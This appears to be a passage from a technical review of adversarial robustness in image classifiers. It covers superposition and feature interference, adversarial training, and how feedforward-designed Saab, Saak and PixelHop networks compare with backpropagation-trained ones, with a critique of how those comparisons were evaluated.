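$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. The network classifies an image with 1 unit of cat and 0.6 of dog as a cat. If an attacker adds 0.3 units of wheel, the cat reading falls to 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 and the dog reading rises to 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84. The network then classifies the image as a dog, although the image still contains more cat than dog. With three neurons and three directions at right angles, adding the wheel would have changed neither reading.

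The overlap does little harm on normal images because wheels rarely appear alongside cats and dogs. It lets a network represent many features, but they interfere with each other somewhat, and an attacker can produce combinations of features that normal images never contain. Small effects also add up. If 400 features each overlap with a target by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.05 changes the target's reading by 1. Linear classifiers fail through the same kind of accumulation, but here the overlaps determine which changes affect the target.

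### What happens when researchers control the overlap

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this on an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input listed pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct class was the one with the most total evidence. A small linear network compressed the input into fewer numbers than there were classes, then predicted the correct class with more than 95% accuracy. Because a formula determines the correct class, the researchers could recompute it after every attack and count only the attacks that left it unchanged.

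They also derived the best attack. To turn class $j$ into class $k$, the attacker should change each piece of evidence in proportion to the overlap between its direction and the difference between the two class directions:

$$\delta_i \propto v_i^\top (v_k - v_j)$$

In the example above, this gives −1 for cat, 1 for dog and 1.4 for wheel, so the attacker gains most by changing the irrelevant feature, wheel. PGD independently found nearly the same attacks. The cosine similarity between its perturbations and the predicted ones was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it kept the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at each tested budget produced no adversarial examples.

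The way these toy networks arrange features may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues found that training arranges features that often occur together so that they interfere less. When features were strongly correlated throughout the data, networks trained from different random seeds arranged them almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred between them. When features were independent, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks transferred. A feedforward-designed network could likewise resist transferred attacks merely because it arranges its features differently.

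The results on real images were less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the pixel changes shifted each class score, and compared these shifts with the overlaps between class directions in the narrow layer. They left out the original class and the class the attack produced, since those two were bound to match.

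| Width of the layer ÷ number of classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: correlation with the overlaps | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100: correlation with the overlaps | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | 66.3% | 66.2% | 67.9% | 70.2% |

In the narrowest networks, the overlaps predict the side effects of an attack very well. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as predicted. But at full width on CIFAR-10, the correlation between overlaps and side effects is only 0.16, so the overlaps account for less than 3% of the variation, and attacks still succeed. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have hundreds of dimensions for ten classes, so crowding in the last layer is a poor explanation for their failures unless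 training reduces the number of dimensions they use. Increasing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, can do this. In a network with no narrow layer, it cut the number of dimensions in use from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. ImageNet classifiers are more crowded to begin with, since a ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions for 1,000 classes.

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Linear classifiers support this narrower claim, because they are vulnerable even though they have no hidden layer in which superposition could occur.

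### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis tested both claims in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They varied superposition by changing sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. Rare features seldom occur together, so they interfere less often and a network can represent more of them with the same neurons. Across 30 models, vulnerability rose with the number of features per neuron, except for a dip where the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per neuron, and in one pair of models it roughly halved the average interference.

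Gorton and Lewis used a single gradient step with a little noise, which is weak compared with the attacks used to re-test defences. The models trained against this attack were also more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

Nobody can count the features of a full-size network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure for ImageNet. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. They reasoned that a layer with more features crowded into it is harder to rewrite, and compared ResNet-18 networks that had been trained against attacks of different strengths. With the same number of patterns allowed, the autoencoder made smaller errors on the more robust networks. They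 could think of no cause other than less crowding, but activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to rewrite, however the features overlap.

A second measurement fits the theory better. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 patterns on average and images attacked with PGD activated 351, as expected if the attack works through many small overlaps. Images attacked with FGSM, however, activated only 128.

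Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different answer with a more explicit measure. They also trained sparse autoencoders, then took each pattern's share $p_i$ of the total activation and computed

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons. Four equally active patterns give $F = 4$, or ψ = 2 in a layer of two neurons. If one pattern has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2. In toy models whose true superposition is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

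Adversarial training sometimes raised the number of effective features and sometimes lowered it. Networks trained on two classes ended up with as many as twice their original number, while networks trained on ten classes lost up to 60%. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features, and networks with 512 gained them. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, but the deep layers gained up to four times as many. The growth in the deep layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

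Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds features to a network with spare capacity and prunes them from one without it. This rules out the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. Interference could still cause adversarial examples, because a network could store more features but arrange them more safely, as Gorton and Lewis's results suggest. The two sets of ResNet-18 results may be compatible, since ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and so leaves the same network less spare capacity. But the data and the measures both differ, and Bereska and colleagues warn that their counts depend on how the autoencoder is trained and are useful only for comparisons.

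In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) investigated why superposition falls in the cases where it does. Using Gorton and Lewis's toy model, Elimadi marked 30 of the 100 features as robust, multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 as non-robust, multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none of them at two of the levels. This would connect the second theory to the third, since a network that drops its non-robust features has fewer features to pack.

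The set-up makes that outcome hard to avoid, though. The attack could change an input by 10% of its typical length, which at the highest sparsity comes to nearly 1. The weak features never exceed 0.2, so the attack could outweigh any of them several times over, and ignoring them hurts the network's performance very little. Elimadi also chose the four levels from the range where adversarial training had the expected effect. The experiment shows that networks drop weak features when attacks can overwhelm them, but the non-robust features of photographs may not be weak in this sense, and Elimadi describes the definition as an approximation.

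### Are real networks in superposition at all?

All of this assumes that trained networks pack unrelated features together. That assumption came partly from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) added evidence by using sparse autoencoders to split some of the mixed neurons in the classifier's early layers into simpler features. The autoencoders also uncovered curve detectors that studies of individual neurons had missed.

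In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata, who helped publish the original evidence, now blames faults in the architecture that overloaded its later layers, and weak tools for studying those layers. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons became broader, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car, but they didn't mix unrelated things.

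Cammarata's best-known figure comes from a language model, Qwen3-32B, in which an estimated 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, similarly found that a neuron in a language model contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Lewis, who had argued a year earlier that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, co-wrote the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). inneratom-ai (2026) disputes this picture in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured 23 language models and found that larger ones need more neurons per token, about 20 times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. That reply doesn't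 yet test the 90% figure.

The language-model figure is weak evidence about image classifiers, which have different layers, data and tasks. The retrained InceptionV1 is much more relevant. If a convolutional classifier can still classify images when nearly all of its late neurons are readable, then not every image model needs superposition.

However, even if each neuron responds to only one feature, features can overlap elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects language models to compress features in the residual stream, the running total that passes between layers, but not in the neurons. Stevinson and colleagues' attacks likewise depend on the angles between class directions, which can overlap even if each neuron responds to only one feature. An interpretable neuron can also be easy to manipulate. A neuron that responds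 only to cars in normal photographs may also respond to a faint pattern that no normal photograph contains.

Cammarata's two versions of InceptionV1 would make a good test of the superposition theory, because they have the same size and training data but differ greatly in how readable their late layers are. If the theory is right, the more readable version should keep more accuracy under equally strong attacks. If both fail at the same perturbation sizes, readable neurons offer no protection by themselves.

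### Locating the loss layer by layer

Other researchers have studied how much robustness each layer loses, whatever its neurons represent. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, treat the first layers as a fixed feature extractor and look for collisions, where two images of different classes can each be changed within the allowed perturbation size so that the extractor gives identical outputs for both. No later layer can then label both changed images correctly.

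If two images have two pixels each, (0.20, 0.60) and (0.50, 0.35), an attacker who can alter both images must change pixels by up to 0.15 to make them identical. But if the classifier's first layer passes on only the sum of each image's pixels, 0.80 and 0.85, changing each pixel by 0.0125 is enough to make the sums equal. The layer makes this pair 12 times easier to confuse, and later layers cannot undo this because they receive only the sums.

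By this measure, only layers that lose information can do harm. If a layer always gives different outputs for different inputs, a later layer could in principle correct any bad choice it makes. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, point out that the method therefore attributes all vulnerability to layers that reduce the number of dimensions. It can't assess most of a convolutional network, because the intermediate layers usually hold more numbers than the image does. The first layer of LeNet-5, for example, turns 1,024 pixels into 4,704 numbers. To address this, they follow a wide layer with a random linear projection to fewer dimensions and then look for collisions. A layer that represents the classes robustly should withstand the projection better than one that encodes the useful information in fragile details.

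*Towards unlocking the mystery of adversarial fragility of neural networks* argues that compression is the root cause of vulnerability. A classifier needs only a few directions in image space to tell the classes apart. If one of these directions is at an angle θ to the line between a cat image and a dog image, an attacker moving along that direction has to cover only cos θ of the distance between the two images, or about a tenth at 84 degrees.

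If compression makes classifiers vulnerable, both feedforward-designed and interpretable networks would be vulnerable too. Kuo and colleagues' feedforward-designed network narrows towards its output exactly as LeNet-5 does, which fits their view that the architecture causes the vulnerability. Interpretable networks may compress even more, since a person can only read a short list of attributes or prototypes. But adversarially trained networks also reduce each image to ten class scores, and they resist attacks far better. So the kind of information a layer discards probably matters more than the amount.

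Failures can also appear in a network's later layers. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* reports that in a ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, the intermediate layers still largely represented the original class after a successful attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ensemble relies on this effect, which matches the sharp rise in active patterns that Gorton and Lewis found in the last stage of their network. Making an early layer transparent, or computing it without backpropagation, may therefore leave the part that fails unchanged.

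### From toy models to full-size classifiers

Toy models are useful because researchers choose the features, so they can set superposition to any level and measure it exactly. Nobody has a list of the features in a full-size classifier, and Gorton and Lewis say they had no way to change superposition there to see how robustness changed. Their ImageNet evidence goes only in the other direction, from robustness to an indirect sign of superposition.

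The toy models' tasks also differ from classifying photographs. Gorton and Lewis's models, like Elimadi's, reconstruct their input, so an attack produces a blurrier copy rather than a wrong label. Stevinson and colleagues' network does classify, but the correct answer is a simple sum that a linear network with enough dimensions can learn perfectly. Once the crowding is gone, such a network has no other weakness to attack. No such formula separates cats from dogs, and a classifier of photographs can have several weaknesses at once.

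If a network is vulnerable for several reasons, an attacker needs to exploit only the one that requires the smallest change to the image. Suppose that interference between superposed features lets an attacker fool a network with changes of 2/255, and that its non-robust features would allow the same at 3/255. Removing all superposition would raise the necessary change by half, but the network's robust accuracy at the standard perturbation budget of 8/255 would still be zero.

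## Side-by-side tests of networks built without backpropagation

Most of these theories predict that a network built without backpropagation will be about as easy to fool as an ordinary one. Kuo and colleagues ran the most direct test of this in 2018. They built the same small network twice, once with backpropagation and once without, and attacked both.

### How the feedforward design sets its weights

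The network has the same layers as LeNet-5. Its convolutional filters come from the Saab transform ("subspace approximation with adjusted bias"), which uses no labels. The transform cuts the training images into overlapping patches of 5 × 5 pixels. One filter gives every pixel the same weight, so it measures the brightness of the patch. The transform then subtracts each patch's average brightness and runs a principal component analysis on what is left. The five components that account for most of the variation become the layer's other filters. For handwritten digits, these are common pieces of pen stroke.

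ReLU causes a problem for such filters, because it discards negative responses. Take a patch of 2 × 2 pixels and the filter (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which picks out a bright left side next to a dark right side. The patch (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) gets a response of 0.8, and its mirror image (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9) gets −0.8. ReLU would turn the −0.8 into zero and lose the mirrored pattern. An older method from the same group, the Saak transform ("subspace approximation with augmented kernels"), adds a negative copy of every filter, so that one of each pair always responds. This doubles the number of filters. The Saab transform instead adds the same large constant to every response:

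$$y_k = a_k^\top x + b, \qquad b \ge \max_x \|x\|$$

Each filter $a_k$ has length 1, so its response to a patch $x$ is at least $-\|x\|$, and adding $b$ makes every response positive or zero. In the example, pixel values between 0 and 1 give a patch a length of at most 2. Adding a bias of 2 gives responses of 2.8 and 1.2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The weights of each pattern filter in the next layer add up to zero, which cancels the bias.

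After max pooling, the second convolutional layer repeats the procedure on the pooled output, with 150 numbers per patch (5 × 5 positions in six maps) and 16 filters. After more pooling, the program drops the brightness responses, leaving 15 maps of 5 × 5, or 375 numbers per image.

The fully connected layers do use labels. If a layer had to map every 7 to the same output, it would have to treat sevens with and without a crossbar alike. So the program first divides the training images of each digit into 12 groups of similar images with k-means clustering, a standard grouping method. This gives 120 groups, and each serves as a pseudo-label. Least-squares regression then finds the weights $W$ that bring the outputs closest to the targets:

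$$\min_W \sum_i \| W x_i - t_i \|^2$$

Here $x_i$ holds the 375 numbers for image $i$ plus a constant 1, and the target $t_i$ has a 1 for the image's own group and a 0 for each of the other 119. The regression has a direct solution for its 376 × 120 = 45,120 weights, so it needs no repeated passes through the data. Two more regressions reduce the 120 outputs to 84 and then to 10, one for each digit.

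### Why the design doesn't hide its gradients

Nothing in this design should cause gradient masking. Since ReLU never clips a response in the convolutional layers, the slope of each response with respect to the patch is the filter, $a_k$. The bias is constant, so it doesn't affect the slope. In the 2 × 2 example, brightening the left pixels by 0.03 and darkening the right ones by 0.03 raises the response by 0.06. An ordinary ReLU layer gives the attacker less information, because the slope is zero wherever a response is negative. Max pooling passes on the slope only for the largest value in each block, but this is also true in networks trained with backpropagation.

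The output layer doesn't block gradient-based attacks either. Defensive distillation blocked them by making the logits so large that the softmax saturated and its gradient nearly vanished. The regression aims for outputs of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest, so a softmax applied to a perfect output would give the correct digit a probability of only $e/(e+9)$, or 23%, which leaves the gradient far from vanishing.

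### Clean accuracy

Kuo and colleagues used a wider version of the network, with 32 and 64 filters, for the colour images of CIFAR-10. They also tested a hybrid with feedforward-designed convolutional layers and backpropagation-trained fully connected layers.

| Design | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 97.2% | 62% |
| Hybrid | 98.4% | 64% |
| Backpropagation | 99.9% | 68% |

The 99.9% figure is probably a mistake. Kuo's (2020) slides, *From Feedforward-Designed Convolutional Neural Networks (FF-CNNs) to Successive Subspace Learning (SSL)*, give it as 99.1% in one place and 99.9% in another, and a follow-up paper from the group also gives 99.1%. With either figure, the feedforward design is somewhat less accurate even before any attack.

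### The attacks

Kuo and colleagues computed FGSM, BIM and DeepFool attacks against each network, then tested both networks on all the altered images. The table shows each network's accuracy on these images.

| Attack | Computed on | MNIST: backpropagation | MNIST: feedforward | CIFAR-10: backpropagation | CIFAR-10: feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Backpropagation network | 6% | 56% | 15% | 21% |
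| BIM | Backpropagation network | 1% | 46% | 12% | 31% |
| DeepFool | Backpropagation network | 2% | 96% | 15% | 59% |
| FGSM | Feedforward network | 34% | 4% | 11% | 6% |
| BIM | Feedforward network | 57% | 1% | 14% | 12% |
| DeepFool | Feedforward network | 97% | 2% | 68% | 16% |

DeepFool sharply lowers the accuracy of the network it targets but transfers poorly to the other. When it targets the backpropagation network, that network drops to 2% accuracy on MNIST and 15% on CIFAR-10, while the feedforward-designed network keeps 96% and 59%. When it targets the feedforward-designed network, that network drops to 2% and 16%, while the backpropagation network keeps 97% on MNIST and 68% on CIFAR-10, where it loses no accuracy. Either test alone would make the network that wasn't targeted look more robust. But DeepFool looks for the smallest change that works, which is the kind that transfers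 worst, so both results reflect the attack more than either network.

The fair comparison is each network's accuracy under attacks computed on that network. By this measure the feedforward design has no advantage, and it does slightly worse under FGSM, with 4% accuracy on MNIST and 6% on CIFAR-10, against 6% and 15% for the backpropagation network. Under the other two attacks, both networks score 1% and 2% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the feedforward network scores 12% and 16%, and the backpropagation network 12% and 15%. Random guessing would score 10%.

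The experiment can't show whether one network is a little more robust than the other, because Kuo and colleagues don't state the budgets for FGSM and BIM. The budgets were probably large, since they describe the altered images as poor in quality and suggest that a system could filter them out. DeepFool has no budget, so the networks should be compared by how far it had to move each image, which the paper doesn't report. If it needed twice the distance on one network, that network would be more robust, even with both at 2%.

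Two results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that the gradient attacks were crude. FGSM reduced the backpropagation network's accuracy to 15% when computed on that network, but to 11% when computed on the feedforward network. One step of FGSM reduced the feedforward network's accuracy to 6%, while the repeated steps of BIM reduced it only to 12%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list both patterns as warning signs, though differences in budget could explain the second. These flaws hardly affect the main conclusion, because a better attack could only lower the accuracies further.

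The 15% and 16% accuracies after DeepFool on CIFAR-10 may not reflect any robustness. DeepFool moves an image to the nearest label other than the network's current one. If the network had already mislabelled the image, the new label may be the right one, so the attack can correct mistakes. The two networks mislabel 32% and 38% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so there are many mistakes the attack could correct.

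### Is the architecture to blame?

Kuo and colleagues rate both designs "Low" on robustness, although they rate the feedforward design much easier to interpret. They conclude that the problem comes from the end-to-end architecture the two networks share and has little to do with how the weights are chosen. In the slides, Kuo says both networks are vulnerable because a direct path leads from the decision layer back to the image. The proposed remedy is to abandon the network architecture.

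Plain linear classifiers are a problem for this explanation because FGSM fools them easily even though they have no stack of layers. The version in the slides still fits them, but only because almost every classifier, including a linear one, has a direct path from output to input. Adversarial training is a bigger problem because it makes a network far more robust by changing only the weights, while the layers and the direct path remain. Robustness can therefore depend heavily on the choice of weights.

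Removing the direct gradient path from a classifier's output to its input would make adversarial examples harder to compute, but it wouldn't make the classifier safe. Adversarial examples can exist without such a path, and query attacks such as Square work even on models with no usable gradient.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that two ways of choosing weights without regard to attacks, backpropagation on clean images and layer-by-layer statistics, each produced a network that attacks defeat. The two networks would also suit Wang and Cullina's layer-by-layer method of judging robustness, since they have the same layers and any difference between them would have to come from the weights.

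### Three feedforward networks at once

A feedforward-designed network takes little computation to build, so Kuo and colleagues suggested using several and combining their answers. They built three that shared their convolutional layers but had different fully connected layers. Two used different starting points for the clustering. For the third, they divided five of the digits into 13 groups each and the other five into 11 each. They then ran DeepFool on each network.

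On MNIST, the attacked network kept 2% accuracy and the other two kept between 78% and 81%. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network kept 15% to 17% and the others 47% to 49%. The attacks transferred better among these three networks than between the two designs, where DeepFool images made from the backpropagation network left the feedforward network with 96% accuracy on MNIST and 59% on CIFAR-10. This is expected because the three networks apply the same filters to the image.

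Kuo and colleagues didn't measure how accurate a majority vote among the three networks would be, but their figures imply a range. With one MNIST network almost always wrong and the other two each right about 80% of the time, the vote would be right on roughly 60% to 80% of digits, depending on how often those two fail on the same ones. That is well below the 97% accuracy of a single unattacked network, even though the attack targeted only one of the three.

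A serious attacker would target all three networks, most obviously by adding up their losses and following the gradient of the sum, which is no harder to compute than the gradient of one loss. Kuo and colleagues didn't try this. Similar attacks have worked well on other ensembles, including Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's twelve MNIST networks and the diverse ensemble that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested. The feedforward ensemble would probably be easier to attack than these because its members share filters, so a change that corrupts the features corrupts them for all three.

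The group studied such ensembles in *Ensembles of feedforward-designed convolutional neural networks* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2019), but measured only accuracy on clean images and ran no attacks. They varied the filter sizes, the subsets of features and the colour formats of the input. Their best ensemble raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 63.7% for a single network to 74.2%, and adding a separate classifier for difficult images raised it to 76.2%. Both results exceed the 68.7% of a single network trained with backpropagation, though an ensemble of backpropagation networks would be a fairer comparison.

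### Saak filtering in front of an ordinary network

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saak Transform* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2018), from the same group, reports much better results against attack. It uses the Saak transform to clean images before an ordinary network classifies them. The transform converts an image into coefficients that measure how strongly each pattern is present, from broad shapes to fine detail. The defense sets the coefficients for the finest details to zero and converts the rest back into an image. The best version for CIFAR-10 set 2,720 of 3,413 coefficients to zero.

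Song and colleagues tested six attacks on 100 images that the unfiltered network had labelled correctly. With filtering, a DenseNet (a deep convolutional network) correctly labelled 92% of the clean CIFAR-10 images and an average of 78.7% of the attacked ones. The best alternative, median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, scored 71.8%. On ImageNet, filtering alone scored 62.7% under attack, but only 69 of the 100 clean images were still labelled correctly. Adding median smoothing raised accuracy to 66.3% on attacked images and 86% on clean ones.

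In all of these tests, Song and colleagues computed the attacks on the unfiltered network and applied the filter afterwards, so the attacker was unaware of it. As one would expect in that setting, the attacks that search for very small changes were the least effective, because a change that only just crosses the decision boundary is easy to undo. Accuracy was 88% under DeepFool and 90% under Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, against 63% under FGSM. Median smoothing also restored accuracy to 83% under both DeepFool and the l2 attack.

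The Saak transform consists of weighted sums and ReLU, and setting chosen coefficients to zero is multiplication by zero, so ordinary software can compute gradients through all of these steps. This casts doubt on Song and colleagues' argument that the filter is hard to attack, even for someone who knows about it, because it isn't differentiable. If some step did block the gradient, the attacker could use a differentiable stand-in for it, as Athalye and colleagues did with JPEG compression and other input transformations.

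### A complete Saak classifier

In *Robustness of Saak Transform Against Adversarial Attacks*, Ramanathan, Manimaran and colleagues (2019) replaced the ordinary network with a system that computes Saak coefficients in several stages, keeps those that best separate the classes and passes them to a classifier. They report how much accuracy each attack removes and conclude that their system outperforms other defences.

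The paper doesn't say directly which model the attacks targeted. A companion paper, *Visualization, Discriminability and Applications of Interpretable Saak Features* (Manimaran, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2019), says the altered images were made to change the predictions of "a pre-trained model". The accuracies under attack in this companion paper match the drops in the first paper to two decimal places, so both papers describe the same experiment. For CIFAR-10, the pre-trained model was presumably VGG-16, the ordinary convolutional network in the comparison. The Saak results are therefore almost certainly transfer results. A DeepFool attack on the Saak classifier itself would also have removed far more than 4 points of accuracy.

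Reporting drops makes the Saak system look better than it is, because it starts from a much lower clean accuracy. Subtracting each drop from the clean accuracy gives these approximate figures for CIFAR-10:

| System | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, no defence | 94.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| VGG-16 with JPEG compression | not stated | 19.3% | 17.7% | 91.0% |
| VGG-16 with non-local means, a denoising filter | not stated | 16.5% | 18.7% | 90.8% |
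| Saak classifier | 74.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 70.4% |

Under DeepFool, the Saak classifier loses only 4.2 points and VGG-16 with JPEG compression loses 3.0, but the Saak classifier ends up about 20 points lower. It also ends up lower on STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs, where it keeps 58.5% accuracy under DeepFool and JPEG compression keeps 64.0%. On MNIST, the paper's table shows the Saak classifier losing less than every other defence under BIM and DeepFool, but under FGSM five other defences lose less than its 4.78 points, and the best of them loses 2.92. The paper nevertheless claims that Saak has the smallest drop under all three attacks.

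The Saak classifier does much better than the filters under FGSM and BIM, but the filters had a harder test. The attacks were computed on the network that filters such as JPEG compression had to protect, not on the Saak classifier. The missing control is a separately trained ordinary network, tested on the same images. Results in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain* suggest what such a network might have scored. Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) computed attacks on one convolutional network, VGG11, at a large budget of 0.1 and tested the images on other networks. VGG11's accuracy fell to 0%, but an ordinary ResNet18 scored 52.2% and an ordinary DenseNet 60.8%. It is therefore not unusual for a network trained by backpropagation to classify half the images correctly when the attack was computed on a different network.

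Other figures in the tests are also odd. The undefended VGG-16 scores exactly 10% under three different attacks, which is the accuracy a classifier gets on CIFAR-10 by giving every image the same label. On MNIST, DeepFool lowers the undefended network's accuracy only from 99.2% to about 86%, whereas it had cut that of Kuo and colleagues' backpropagation network to 2%. Either the MNIST attack was badly set up or it targeted some other network.

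The system may also depend on backpropagation. Manimaran and colleagues tried four classifiers on the Saak coefficients. The best on CIFAR-10 was a multilayer perceptron, a small fully connected network normally trained by backpropagation. It reached 74.6% accuracy, the same figure that Ramanathan and colleagues give for their system. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, reached 64.4%.

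### Do perturbations sit in the fine detail?

The Saak defences rest on the idea that adversarial changes are mostly high-frequency, meaning they vary rapidly from pixel to pixel, like fine texture. If so, a filter could remove them without changing the shapes people recognise. Song and colleagues found that the fine-detail coefficients of FGSM images varied much more than those of clean images, while the broad-shape coefficients looked about the same.

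But they saw this most clearly after dividing each coefficient's change by its normal range, which is very small for fine detail in natural images. Suppose a broad-shape coefficient normally ranges over 10 units and a fine-detail one over 0.1. An attack that changes both by 0.2 changes the first by 2% of its normal range and the second by 200%. So a perturbation can stand out in the high frequencies by this measure without being concentrated there. An attack computed on an unprotected network also isn't designed to avoid the high frequencies, but an attacker who knows that a filter will remove them can put the whole change in other frequencies.

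Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack, one of the six, already did this unintentionally. It changes a few pixels by a lot, and the changes remained visible as coloured patches after filtering. Song and colleagues explain that the changes had spread into the low frequencies. The filtered network kept 68%, against 85% for median smoothing.

Deliberate low-frequency attacks also work. *WaveTransform* (2020) splits an image into wavelet bands, ranging from broad shapes to the finest diagonal detail, and attacks only chosen bands. In all four of its comparisons, changing only the broad-shape band left the classifier with lower accuracy than changing only the finest band (3.1% versus 13.8% in one comparison). Attacking all three detail bands together was sometimes more effective than attacking the broad-shape band alone, so fine detail matters too, but a defence that covers only fine detail leaves the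 classifier vulnerable to low-frequency attacks.

Weakening fine detail can also reduce accuracy on clean images. In one setting with 53 coefficients per block, Song and colleagues kept 84% accuracy on clean images when they weakened the finest 42, but only 68% when they weakened 44.

Liao and colleagues found some support for a milder version of the idea. They replaced the first few layers of standard networks with a fixed discrete cosine transform, the frequency analysis used in JPEG, and trained the remaining layers as usual. They then attacked each network separately with 100 steps of white-box PGD. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.01, the transform raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 from 24.1% to 26.4% and that of a DenseNet from 0.8% to 18.5%. In further experiments, they linked the gain to better use of low frequencies.

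However, that budget is less than a third of the usual 8/255, and the gain varies a lot between architectures. When Liao and colleagues attacked the frequencies directly, the accuracy of most of the modified networks fell to nearly zero. This test is unfair to the networks, because even the smaller of its two budgets allowed pixel changes of up to 0.122, or about 31 brightness levels.

### PixelHop and green learning

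Kuo's group has since dropped the network architecture, as the slides proposed. *PixelHop* (2019) keeps the Saab transform but applies it to increasingly large neighbourhoods around each pixel. It then reduces the number of features with label-guided regression, joins the results from all stages and passes them to a classifier. *PixelHop++* (2020) is a smaller version. Both papers focus on accuracy and efficiency, and there seems to be no published attack on either system.

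In *Green Learning*, a survey of this line of work, Kuo and Madni (2022) say that nobody yet knows how to design attacks that are specifically effective against these systems, or how to make the systems more resilient. But they expect attacks designed for deep networks to be harmless, reasoning that the transforms are fitted to clean training data and will filter out small changes.

The 2018 experiment is evidence against this. Adversarial images computed on the backpropagation network lowered the feedforward network's accuracy on MNIST from 97.2% to 56% with FGSM and 46% with BIM, and on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 21% with FGSM and 31% with BIM. The Saab filters didn't remove those changes, although the changes may have been large. The result may not carry over exactly to the newer systems, which differ from that network in several ways, but Kuo and Madni offer no measurements that contradict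 it.

Attacking PixelHop shouldn't require new methods. The later Saab transform drops the bias, which leaves plain weighted sums, and an attacker can compute gradients through those and through the regression. If the final classifier is a random forest, which has no useful gradient, the attacker could train a differentiable substitute for that step or use a query attack on the whole system. Nobody has reported trying, so the absence of a successful attack doesn't show that PixelHop is robust.

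Designs of this kind may also be vulnerable to tampering with their training data. They compute their filters from the statistics of that data, so someone who can alter the data can alter the filters. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2019) derives the alteration that, within a limit on the total change to the data, turns the components learned by principal component analysis furthest from the true ones. Backpropagation-trained networks are vulnerable to such tampering too, but the attacker rarely has an exact solution.

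### Scattering networks and other forward-built designs

Scattering networks go further than Kuo's designs because they don't learn their filters at all. The filters are wavelets, short wave patterns of fixed sizes and directions, and the network averages the magnitude of each response over a neighbourhood. The transform is provably 1-Lipschitz, which means that a change to the image never changes the features by a larger amount, measured by l2 distance.

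The guarantee is not enough to protect a classifier against small changes to an image. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018) put a single linear layer on top of scattering features, trained it on ImageNet and attacked it with the sign of the gradient. The classifier labeled the altered picture of a tiger cat a "magnetic compass". The paper shows an example but gives no success rate, and the classifier was weak even without an attack, with 17.4% accuracy. Still, the reason for the failure is general. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by 0.01 moves the image by an l2 distance of 3.9. The guarantee allows the features to move just as far, and the linear layer adds up the effects.

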